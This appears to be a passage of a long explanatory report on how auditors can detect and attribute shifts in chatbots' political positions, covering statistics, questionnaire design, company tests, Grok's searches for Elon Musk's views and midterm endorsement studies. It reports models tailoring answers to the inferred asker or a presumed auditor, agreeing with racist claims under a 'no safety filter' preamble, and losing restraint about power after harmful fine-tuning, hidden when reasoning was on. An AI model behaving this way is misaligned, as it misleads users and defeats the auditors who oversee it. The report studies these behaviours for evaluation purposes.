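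Richter and colleagues tried this on toxic language and translation, not politics. When they deliberately removed the safety training from Llama 3, the test detected even the mildest versions of this change almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. An auditor could replace the toxicity score with a stance score. But the auditor also needs the old version's answer to every new question, so someone has to store a large number of its answers before the owner retires it.

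A cheaper approach is to monitor for any change and run the political survey only after an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token, which some providers disclose. They set a very strict threshold, flagging a change only when the difference in probabilities was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4. xAI did not reply when they asked about suspected changes. Monitoring an endpoint this way costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it covers the API and not the consumer app, and an alarm could come from new hardware rather than a new prompt. For providers that reveal only the text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a test using inputs for which a tiny change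 in the model visibly alters the output.

### How many answers are enough?

An auditor who finds no change may have asked too few questions to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as one that a test at the 0.05 level would catch 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference.

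Suppose a chatbot favours rent control in 50% of its answers, and the auditor wants to detect a move to 60%. With $n$ answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to ten percentage points gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 390$$

Detecting a five-point change instead of a ten-point one takes four times as many answers, nearly 1,600 per version. Detecting a ten-point change at the Bonferroni threshold for 1,040 tests takes about 1,200 per version. Refusals increase the number of requests needed. Grok 4.3 refused 80% of the time in Timoneda's abortion conversations, and at that rate an auditor would need about 1,950 requests to get 390 answers that take a position.

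Collecting answers through the API costs little. At the prices in the earlier estimate for Grok 4.3, 390 new answers on each of 20 topics cost about $26 a week, and 1,200 per topic cost about $80. Consumer apps are harder to audit because someone may have to enter each question by hand.

These figures assume independent answers. Ten answers to each of 39 questions can reliably show that a chatbot changed on those questions. They are weaker evidence about its politics in general, because its answers to 39 other questions might have changed less. Kaplan found that using several paraphrases of the same question could triple the variance of a comparison, so an auditor who needed 390 answers would then need almost 1,200. Adding new questions is therefore usually more informative than rephrasing existing ones.

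### Calibrating the survey

Kaplan argues that auditors should test a survey before trusting it, as technicians test a laboratory scale by repeating measurements and weighing objects of known mass. The study tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for safety traits such as declining to gain more power or resources than a task requires.

The procedure begins with a null test. Kaplan sampled each of 40 set-ups twice without changing anything, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about power and resources, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An auditor of Grok could run the survey twice under one prompt, preferably on different days.

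Kaplan also made changes of known size by training the models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then measured how much less often each model gave the acceptable answer about power and resources. The table shows the change for Qwen in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
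|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With Qwen's reasoning off, larger doses of harmful answers produced larger changes in the survey results. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the results barely changed until 90% of the answers were harmful. An auditor who had tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model that behaved very differently with it off. Political steering may not work the same way, but this result is a good reason to test a chatbot at more than one reasoning level.

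In a political audit, the known changes could be system prompts of increasing strength, from a sentence asking for slightly more attention to property owners to an order to oppose every rent cap. Adding a few harmless edits would show how much the survey answers change when the political instructions stay the same. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice in the conversation before each question, and with reasoning on, Qwen's answers about power and resources barely changed. But the study did not test closed models, provider updates or edits to a system prompt, although *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the earlier paper behind the method, lists system-prompt changes among the method's possible uses.

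Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. The AI model that scored the answers accounted for only 2 to 16% of it, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. Adding questions therefore improved precision more than a better scoring model would have. The questions also need to cover separate subjects. In a preliminary run, the average across seven traits hardly moved even though two of them had shifted by 16 to 18 points.

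Finally, an auditor who finds "no change" should also report how large a change the survey could have missed. Suppose support for rent control is 50% in 390 answers collected before an update and 52% in 390 collected after it. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −4 to +8. Kaplan would report that any change was probably no larger than eight points in either direction. These results would not justify a newspaper's claim that "Grok's views on housing have not changed."

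## Do political questionnaires measure a chatbot's politics?

A questionnaire can pass every statistical check without measuring a chatbot's politics. Most audits use questionnaires written for people, on the assumption that a chatbot's answers reveal a fairly stable position.

### How the scoring works

In the Political Compass Test, online since 2001, people rate how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. Their answers place them on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The scoring is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves that score by an average of 1.11 points.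 The same change to one of the 43 social propositions moves the social score by an average of 0.47 points. The remaining proposition, about predatory multinationals, has no effect. Someone answering at random would typically land about two points from the centre on the economic axis, so a small difference between two single runs of the test means little.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used the same propositions but scored them differently. They labelled each one left, right or non-political and averaged the answers on a single scale from −2 to +2. They labelled a proposition about astrology non-political, although the website scores it, and counted the one about multinationals, which the website ignores. "Political Compass scores" from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

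They also used 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology, a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups, and scored the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Their third instrument was 1,540 questions from Pew opinion polls conducted between 2017 and 2021. Here they compared the model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the options to match another. With $K$ equally spaced options, the distance between model $M$ and Democrats $D$ is

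$$W(M,D)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lvert F_M(k)-F_D(k)\rvert$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Suppose the options run from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5%, Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and the model answers "somewhat favour". Its distance is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.40 from the Republicans, so the question counts as closer to Democrats, even though a fifth of Republicans gave the same answer.

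### How much the format matters

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues asked whether the Political Compass test gives a stable reading of a model's politics or is a "spinning arrow". Researchers usually forced models to pick one of the test's four options, but models often answered differently when they could write freely. Their positions also changed with the wording of the prompt, a finding Barmettler (2026) cites in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

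Debevc and colleagues measured this sensitivity in September 2026 by testing eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text, answer labels and option order, and repeated the tests at three levels of numerical precision. They recorded the probability the model gave each option instead of sampling one answer. They also reversed the options and labels, because otherwise a model that always picked the first option could score more than four points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of the propositions.

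The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average, so wording alone does not explain the lean that earlier studies found. But changing only the questionnaire's language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. An auditor who surveyed a chatbot in English one month and French the next could mistake that shift for a change in its politics.

The study also shows why a score near the centre can mislead. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" almost 80% of the time, but it scored near the centre because its answers pointed left or right no more consistently than coin tosses would. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed toward the libertarian left. When Debevc and colleagues told that model to act as a centrist, it chose far fewer extreme options, but most of its answers still pointed the same way.

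One of the introductory texts asked the model to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this text moved every version toward the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale, and agreement that astrology explains many things rose by 1.20, so the models seem to have become more willing to agree with whatever they were shown. A system prompt that encourages a chatbot to be less guarded could have a similar effect, which would look like a change of ideology to an auditor who saw only the compass score.

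A large shift on the compass also doesn't guarantee an equally large shift elsewhere. Political role descriptions moved the larger models by several points on the questionnaire, but only modestly affected their judgments of whether a text was hate speech. Judging hate speech is quite different from giving political advice, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using compass points to predict what users will experience.

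### Who does the model think is asking?

Sycophancy could affect a survey even if the auditor never states a view. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's answers depend on who appears to be asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, with no system prompt.

When the user did not introduce themselves, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their compass scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 and their typology scores from −0.70 to −0.18. They were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of the poll questions, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

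The researchers then took the 500 most partisan poll questions and added one sentence before each, leaving the question and the options unchanged. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who was asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the "not stated" result |
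| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

For a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, it fell to only 14 to 15%. On the Political Compass propositions, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50. The average move toward the conservative was about eight times as large as the average move toward the progressive.

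To explain the asymmetry, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the stated asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when it was a conservative Republican. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how a model adapts its answers to an auditor it treats as wanting left-leaning ones.

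There is very strong evidence that answers change with the stated asker, but weaker evidence that the default lean comes from a guess about the auditor. The models rated the default asker's ideology at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). They also had to give the expected answer and their own answer in the same reply, so the 75% may partly reflect what they considered the correct answer.

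Another test counts against the stronger claim. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a survey from the mail. If models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have received noticeably less Democratic answers. On average, answers to the retiree moved away from Democrats by only 0.032 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 was an exception, with its answers moving 0.14 for the ordinary American. But two of these introductions mentioned a survey, so they may still have suggested that a pollster was involved.

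Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models furthest to the left moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. But the shift is calculated using the starting score, and a model further left has more room to move right. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Some of the shift may be obedience, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. The shift was smaller, but in the same direction, when the asker was introduced as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, which is harder to misread that way. Some accommodation of the asker's politics therefore remains without the ambiguous sentence.

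### Does the bias cancel when a chatbot is compared with itself?

An auditor looking for steering might reply that a constant bias doesn't matter. If a questionnaire makes Grok look ten points too far left in both June and July, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. Let $D$ be the position the model would take whoever was asking, and $A$ its adjustment to the person it thinks is asking. The measured change is then

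$$Y_2-Y_1=(D_2-D_1)+(A_2-A_1)$$

The bias cancels only if $A_1=A_2$. An edited system prompt can make them differ by changing what audience the model infers or how strongly it favors answers that would please that audience.

The table below uses invented figures to show two edits that an ordinary survey could not tell apart. Edit A tells the chatbot to favour conservative arguments. Edit B gives it no political instruction, but says that most of its users are conservatives. Each figure is the share of answers closer to Democrats.

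| Stated asker | Old prompt | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| Progressive Democrat | 89% | 75% | 89% |
| Conservative Republican | 30% | 16% | 30% |

When the survey doesn't say who is asking, both edits lower the share by 14 points. Repeating it with the asker's politics stated shows that edit A changes the answers for everyone, while edit B changes them only for people who haven't revealed their politics. Edit B still matters because most users probably don't mention their party, but an auditor would be wrong to report that it made the chatbot more conservative with everyone.

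The opposite mistake is possible too. A survey in neutral language would give Grok little tone to copy, so its answers might barely change after an edit like the July 2025 line about matching the tone of other people's posts.

The default lean also makes a questionnaire better at detecting some edits than others. If a model already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions, a push to the left can switch its side on only the remaining quarter, while a push to the right can switch it on far more. An auditor worried about both should include plenty of questions on which the current version is near the middle or leans right.

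### Grading answers in the chatbot's own words

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*, published on 24 June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots 30 political questions each and recorded whether each written answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, did so in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

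Written answers are closer to ordinary use than a choice between four lettered options, but the Post's system prompt limited them to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic on the forum LessWrong repeated the test in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* and removed these restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
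|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The critic's run with the Post's prompt | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, with fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0.0% |

For the last row, the critic kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

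System prompt instructions about length and style, with no political content, more than doubled the share of one-sided answers from GPT-5.5. An owner who shortened a chatbot's replies to fit a social media post might therefore make them more one-sided without meaning to. The Post's figures may be a fair description of very short answers but a poor one of what most people read in a chat window.

Counting sides also misses some of the slant in the critic's own results. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the final condition showed at least some preference for the left, although most included both sides. For Claude the figure was 29.5%. As a reader pointed out in the comments, a chatbot could describe both positions fairly and recommend the left-wing policy every time, and the Post's method would class it as balanced.

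### Votes on real Swiss laws

Barmettler compared a questionnaire with decisions on actual legislation. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and covered policies such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. On average, the models agreed most with the left.

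Nine leading models then voted Yes or No on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using summaries from the official voter booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German summaries, which left eight models for the comparison. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict how it would vote on the referendums. On Smartvote, the eight models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

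Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a law has stated costs. However, Smartvote did not ask only about principles, since its minimum-wage question named a figure of 4,000 francs a month. Some of the difference may come from which proposals reached a referendum.

Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large show how caution can look like a political leaning. Grok voted Yes on only three of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative vote. A model that always votes No will agree with each party as often as that party recommends No. If a new system prompt made Grok more cautious about change, Grok would seem to move toward the parties that opposed the most proposals.

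Another weakness of the referendums is that their results may be in a model's training data, which could explain why GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in the match rate on votes held after a model's release, but the models with enough such votes to check had only eight each. A newer release will have been trained on more of the results, which makes referendums risky for comparing releases. The problem is smaller when an auditor tests two system prompts on one model, because the training data is the same for both.

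### The companies' tests of their own models

OpenAI tests whether a slanted question produces a slanted answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative. One version of the border question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another says the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

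- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most conversations aren't about politics, so users can't infer from it how often political answers are biased. The bias test doesn't cover web search.

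Charged liberal questions pulled OpenAI's models furthest from objectivity, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative askers moved models the most. Both findings could be true. If a model normally sits at −1 on a left-right scale, a liberal question might move it to −1.5 and a conservative one to +1. The conservative question would have moved it four times as far, but the liberal question would have left it further from zero.

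Anthropic asks a chatbot for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives and compares the two responses. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check that used GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Small gaps between the leading models are therefore weak evidence that one is more even-handed than another.

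*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses matched requests but looks for subtler differences in tone. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, then offered a narrower critique hedged with distinctions. The paper's sentiment score measures how evenly a model treats such pairs. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%, far below the figures in Anthropic's test of older models.

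Their second measure, "helpfulness consistency", is less useful for detecting bias than its name suggests because it averages the helpfulness of all responses. A model that helped only the left would score 50%, the same as one that gave everybody partial help.

### What each test counts as neutral

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Each test uses its own definition, and a slanted chatbot could pass any of these tests.

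| Test | What counts as neutral | How a slanted chatbot could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | The centre of a scale that dates from 2001 | Strong views that cancel each other out |
| Pew poll questions | Equal closeness to Democrats and Republicans | Backing one party on the economy and the other on social issues |
| Washington Post | Arguments from both sides | Always recommending the same side |
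| Swiss referendums | Similar agreement with left and right parties | Rejecting proposals from both sides |
| OpenAI's slanted questions | Objective answers, whatever the user's slant | Relying on slanted sources found by web search |
| Anthropic's paired requests | Equal treatment of opposing requests | Leaning one way when the user takes no side |

These definitions also conflict. When the Post asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Post counts that as balance, but The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position contradicts scientific consensus or human rights. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by requiring balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This limit is sensible, but the chatbot's owner still decides which viewpoints are legitimate.

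Grok's results show how much the choice of test matters. Grok 4 scored very well on Anthropic's measure, Grok 4.3 leaned left in the Post's test, Grok 4.20 voted against almost everything in Switzerland, and Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans in Convovo's midterm test. Some of this may reflect real differences between releases, but nobody can tell how much when each release was tested differently.

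### Choosing a test for tracking change

An auditor can detect steering without defining neutrality, but the test has to stay the same and show which way the answers moved. Pew's poll results from 2017 to 2021 are a poor guide to the political centre today, but they can still serve as a fixed reference. Even simple quizzes can detect a large change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used them to follow seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

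Consistency scores are less suitable on their own because they don't show which side a chatbot favors. On Phan and colleagues' sentiment measure, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4% and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. Grok 4.3 treated opposing subjects less evenly, but the score would have fallen whether the model had become harsher toward the left or the right.

The best way to track a chatbot's politics is probably to use a set of questions like OpenAI's, which asks about the same topic neutrally and from both sides, and have an outsider score the political direction of each answer. Comparing answers to the different versions of a question shows whether the chatbot has changed its position or its response to particular users. The auditor should leave length and style to the chatbot's own system prompt, count refusals separately, as Timoneda does, and keep some questions private so that the owner cannot train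 the model on them. The auditor can also ask a few hundred poll questions, with and without saying who is asking, as an inexpensive way to spot possible changes.

An owner can also narrow the range of positions a chatbot will argue for without moving its default position. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured this range by having models write essays on the Political Compass propositions while playing eight extreme political roles. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 were both within a point of the centre by default, but GPT-4's essays covered 45% of the compass and DeepSeek-V2's less than 6%. An auditor who recorded only the default positions would have missed this difference.

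## How can an auditor tell what caused a shift, and whether the owner intended it?

A confirmed shift in a chatbot's politics may have happened because someone edited the system prompt, the company retrained the model, or the search tool started returning different pages. Any of these changes can happen because the owner wanted different politics, because an employee acted alone, or by mistake, and the chatbot's answers may look the same in each case. Outsiders can test fairly well which change happened, but they rarely have direct evidence of who wanted it.

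| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | The old prompt brings back the old answers on the same model | The shift appears under an unchanged prompt |
| Retraining | The shift arrives with a new release and persists with the prompt fixed and search off | Old and new releases give the same answers under the same conditions |
| Different search results | Supplying the pages from the earlier date brings back the old answers | The shift persists with search off |
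| Memory of the user | The shift disappears in a fresh account | Unrelated accounts show the same shift |
| Accident | The change causes faults that serve nobody, and the company quickly reverses it | The change matches an aim the owner had already stated |
| Employee acting alone | The company's log shows one person's edit and no approval | Messages show that a superior asked for it |

An auditor can check the first four rows by running tests, but checking the last two depends mostly on the company's records. A shift can also have several causes, as when a company retrains a model and rewrites its prompt in the same week.

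### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced this on the first attempt on 11 July, by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The visible reasoning began with a note that Grok had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The reasoning gave Musk's "influence" as the justification, and Grok answered "Israel".

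The search queries are the best evidence because they record what the system did. Grok's written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model's explanation can leave out what caused its answer. Neither shows that Musk's posts determined the answer, because Grok might have answered "Israel" without reading them.

The behaviour also varied. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements instead, and got the answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok wrote a long reply despite the one-word limit, with a table comparing the two sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

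Willison doubted that a hidden instruction caused the searches for Musk's views, because Grok readily repeated its system prompt, and neither the prompt nor the description of its search tools mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide when someone asked for its own. The change in wording supports this guess, because Grok searched for Musk's views when someone asked what Grok itself thought.

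xAI soon gave much the same explanation. By 13 July, The Decoder reports, a developer's comment in the prompt described the behaviour as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July xAI added the line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The promised fix suggests that xAI itself traced the behaviour to the model and used the prompt edit as a stopgap. The claim that Grok had stopped searching for Musk's views rests on xAI's statement. Repeating the same questions many times under both prompts would test it.

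Grok's behaviour was more likely an unintended result of training than a deliberate attempt to make it echo Musk. An owner who wanted to do that covertly would probably have hidden the searches, and xAI disowned the behaviour within days. Still, the absence of an instruction doesn't rule out training that rewarded agreement with Musk, and xAI had an obvious reason to prefer the innocent explanation, which Willison had already published.

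### What Grok and GPT recommended in the midterms

Convovo's study of the 2026 midterms is harder to interpret. In the main test, on 21 October, the models had web search but no list of candidates. The counts below cover three answers in each of 479 races and are calculated from 林's totals.

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
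| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |

The headline figures of 97% and 92% use only the first two columns, but Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) wrongly applies Grok's 92% to all the races in the study.

The models weren't simply backing likely winners. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's 24 October report.

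Grok and GPT also drew on different sources. X appeared in the search results for 41% of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%. Grok's results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so those deals may have influenced which sources GPT used. GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Grok was more likely to look up both candidates, and more likely to favour the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal.

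OpenAI objects that the API is not ChatGPT, and that the prompt demanded a recommendation. This is fair about ordinary use, since the Algorithms+Elections Project tested people's own ChatGPT accounts and its judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers about voting. But the project also found slight partisan differences in what the answers emphasised. Convovo's Tapan Parikh argues that a political lean could matter when someone asks which election issues are important, a question ChatGPT has less reason to refuse.

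### What turning off search can show

Parikh attributes GPT's picks to its weights and Grok's to its searches. The main evidence about Grok comes from a follow-up test with search off and the candidates and parties listed. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, so at least 92% of its answers were refusals, compared with 26% in the main test.

Convovo had both turned off search and listed the candidates, so either change could explain the refusals. Without search, Grok may have had too little information to choose. But a list of names with party labels also makes the question look more like a request for a party endorsement, which Grok may have been trained to decline. Convovo also tried the original wording with search off, which changes only one condition, but a model trained before the primaries may refuse because it doesn't know who is running. Running the test with search on and the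 candidates listed would help. If Grok still chose Republicans, the list could not be what made it refuse.

Refusals also hide any preference Grok might have had. In the earlier 30-race sample, Grok picked only three candidates, all Democrats. Its Republican lean may well have weakened, because if it had still chosen Democrats in only 8% of its picks, three in a row would happen about once in 1,750 attempts. But those three races may have been unusual, perhaps with a Republican in a scandal, so Bot Mutiny goes too far in saying the lean "disappeared".

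Parikh's conclusion is better supported for GPT, which chose 24 Democrats and one Republican in the same sample, almost the same ratio as before. Changing two conditions at once is less of a problem when the result stays the same, because a real effect would be hidden only if the other effect cancelled it out. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant to the choice of sources and topics, an explanation that therefore fits Grok better than GPT. Even for GPT, a preference in the weights doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

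Search could affect Grok's choices through the queries the model writes, the search engine's ranking of pages, or the pages themselves, which other people write. An auditor could separate these causes by giving Grok the pages GPT had found, and GPT the pages Grok had found. If Grok then chose Democrats, the pages would be causing its choices. If it still chose Republicans, the cause would be in the model or its instructions. The benchmark *MillStone* (2025) uses a similar idea, measuring how far nine models change their stance when given arguments for opposite sides of an issue. Running Grok's queries through another search engine would show how much the ranking contributed.

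The 1,240 tokens that Convovo could not read are another possible cause. Begeek reports them in "certain" requests, but 林 and Bot Mutiny write that every request included them. The difference matters because Convovo could have compared answers with and without the text if only some requests had included it. xAI's developer documentation says that its servers automatically add "pre-defined tokens" to help process a request, so the text may be harmless. An auditor could easily check by turning search off and counting again. If most of the extra tokens vanish, they were probably directions for the search tool. Those directions might still include a preference for certain sources, in which case the follow-up would have removed that preference too.

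An older result points the other way. On election day in November 2025, PJ Media (2025) reported that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket when given a sample Virginia ballot. This is weak evidence that Musk's company then pushed Grok to the right, because the report rests on screenshots and involved a different release. Some of the apparent reversal may also come from how people asked. A ballot lists the candidates, as Convovo's follow-up did, and Grok's three choices in the 30-race sample were Democrats too.

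### When the sources change

Outsiders can alter a chatbot's answers by publishing pages for it to find. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. An auditor comparing Claude's answers from the two rounds could have found a shift that began outside Anthropic.

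In Japan, a common source of information may have produced the same lean in several companies' models. During the last week of the February 2026 general election, Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and collected 36,300 responses. According to Stanford APARC, the models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party, and the researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. Three American companies are very unlikely to have all chosen to favor that party, so when rival chatbots lean the same way, an auditor should look first for something they share.

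### How much models change between ordinary releases

A new release can score differently without anyone having a political aim. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive generations of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, with each question worded three ways. From one generation to the next, a family's score on a test rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points, across 40 such comparisons.

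In simulations of models whose true accuracy never changed, chance alone moved scores by an average of 2.2 points. The real average change was about 3.6 times as large. Growth in model size doesn't explain it, since the average was still 7.7 points between generations of the same size. Scores also often moved back. Qwen's score on a test of social stereotypes rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0% in the next generation.

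None of these tests measured a left-right position, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, so auditors cannot use the eight points as a threshold for Grok. But the study is a good reason not to treat every statistically significant change between releases as steering, since two ordinary releases will usually differ.

Auditors need to know how much answers to the political survey itself normally change from one release to the next. They could give the survey to pairs of successive releases from other companies and see where Grok's change ranks. If nothing unusual happened to Grok, its change has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest when compared with 19 others. With only four others, that chance is 1 in 5, so ranking first would be weak evidence that something unusual had happened. The releases would also have to cover the same period, because a major news event could shift every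 company's models.

### How training changes a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how such changes can arise. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and stopped at intervals to ask 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. For a stance $s$, the change between two points in training is

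$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

where $v(s)$ is the average probability of that stance. An $M_s$ of 0.10 for "support" means that support became ten percentage points more likely.

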